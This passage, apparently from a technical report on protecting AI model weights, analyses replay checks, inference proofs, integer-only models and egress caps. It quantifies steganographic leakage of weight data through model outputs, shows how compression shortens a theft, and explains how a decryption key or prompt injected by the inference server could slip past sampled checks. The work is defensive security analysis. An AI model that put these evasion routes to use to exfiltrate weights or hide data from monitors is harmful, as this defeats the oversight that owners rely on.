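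At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, proving a terabyte of text a day would cost about $7.8 million a day, even for this fairly small model. Proving only one answer in 10,000 would cut that to about $780. Unlike replay, this method doesn't require the checking machine to have a copy of the weights. But the proofs reveal a little about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would be enough to expose a secret model, so they would have to stay inside the building. Solberg says Anthropic's FlashProve system hides the weights but does not check sampling.

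Solberg removes rounding differences by replacing the model with a version that computes only in whole numbers. An owner who served customers with that version could replay answers exactly, so rounding would cause no mismatches and no proof would be needed. The whole-number version loses some accuracy. Perplexity rose by 8.3% for one model, though two others scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests.

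### Combining the check with an egress limit

The slowdown from a replay check doesn't always multiply with the slowdown from a cap. A terabyte of text a day is about 500 billion tokens at two bytes each. If each token can hide 0.08 bits, 5 gigabytes of weight data can leak per day, and leaking a 1-terabyte model takes 200 days.

If the owner compresses the answers and lowers the cap to 90 gigabytes, the same 500 billion tokens still leave with the same 5 gigabytes of hidden data, so the theft still takes 200 days. A lower cap slows the theft only if it reduces the number of tokens. With a tenth as many tokens, the theft would take 2,000 days. In either case, the thief can shorten the theft by compressing the weights. A 16-fold reduction would cut 200 days to 12.5.

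The two defences still complement each other. A replay check that runs after answers are sent can't stop an attacker who ignores the alarm and sends everything at once from thousands of servers, but the cap on outgoing data gives the owner time to respond. The owner could also hold back each answer until it passes the check, though this would delay the answers. And if every outgoing message has to match a logged prompt, the attacker can't use the rest of the cap to send raw data.

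### What still gets through

Small secrets can leak even if the verifier checks every answer. At 0.08 bits per token, a 256-bit decryption key needs 3,200 tokens, or a few long answers. If the verifier checks only one answer in 10,000, an attacker can put the whole key into a single answer with a 0.01% chance of that answer being checked. Random checks work against bulk theft because stealing a terabyte would take hundreds of millions of answers. The risk to small secrets is one more reason to keep the key in separate hardware.

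A replay check also accepts any output the model was meant to produce. Answers collected for distillation match perfectly because they are the model's normal outputs. Rinberg and colleagues likewise exclude the case where a model is meant to reveal its own weights, since the trusted copy would produce the same text.

A separate gateway should also record each prompt as the client sent it. If the inference server could add text to a prompt before logging it, it could insert weight data and get the model to repeat it, and the replay would still match.
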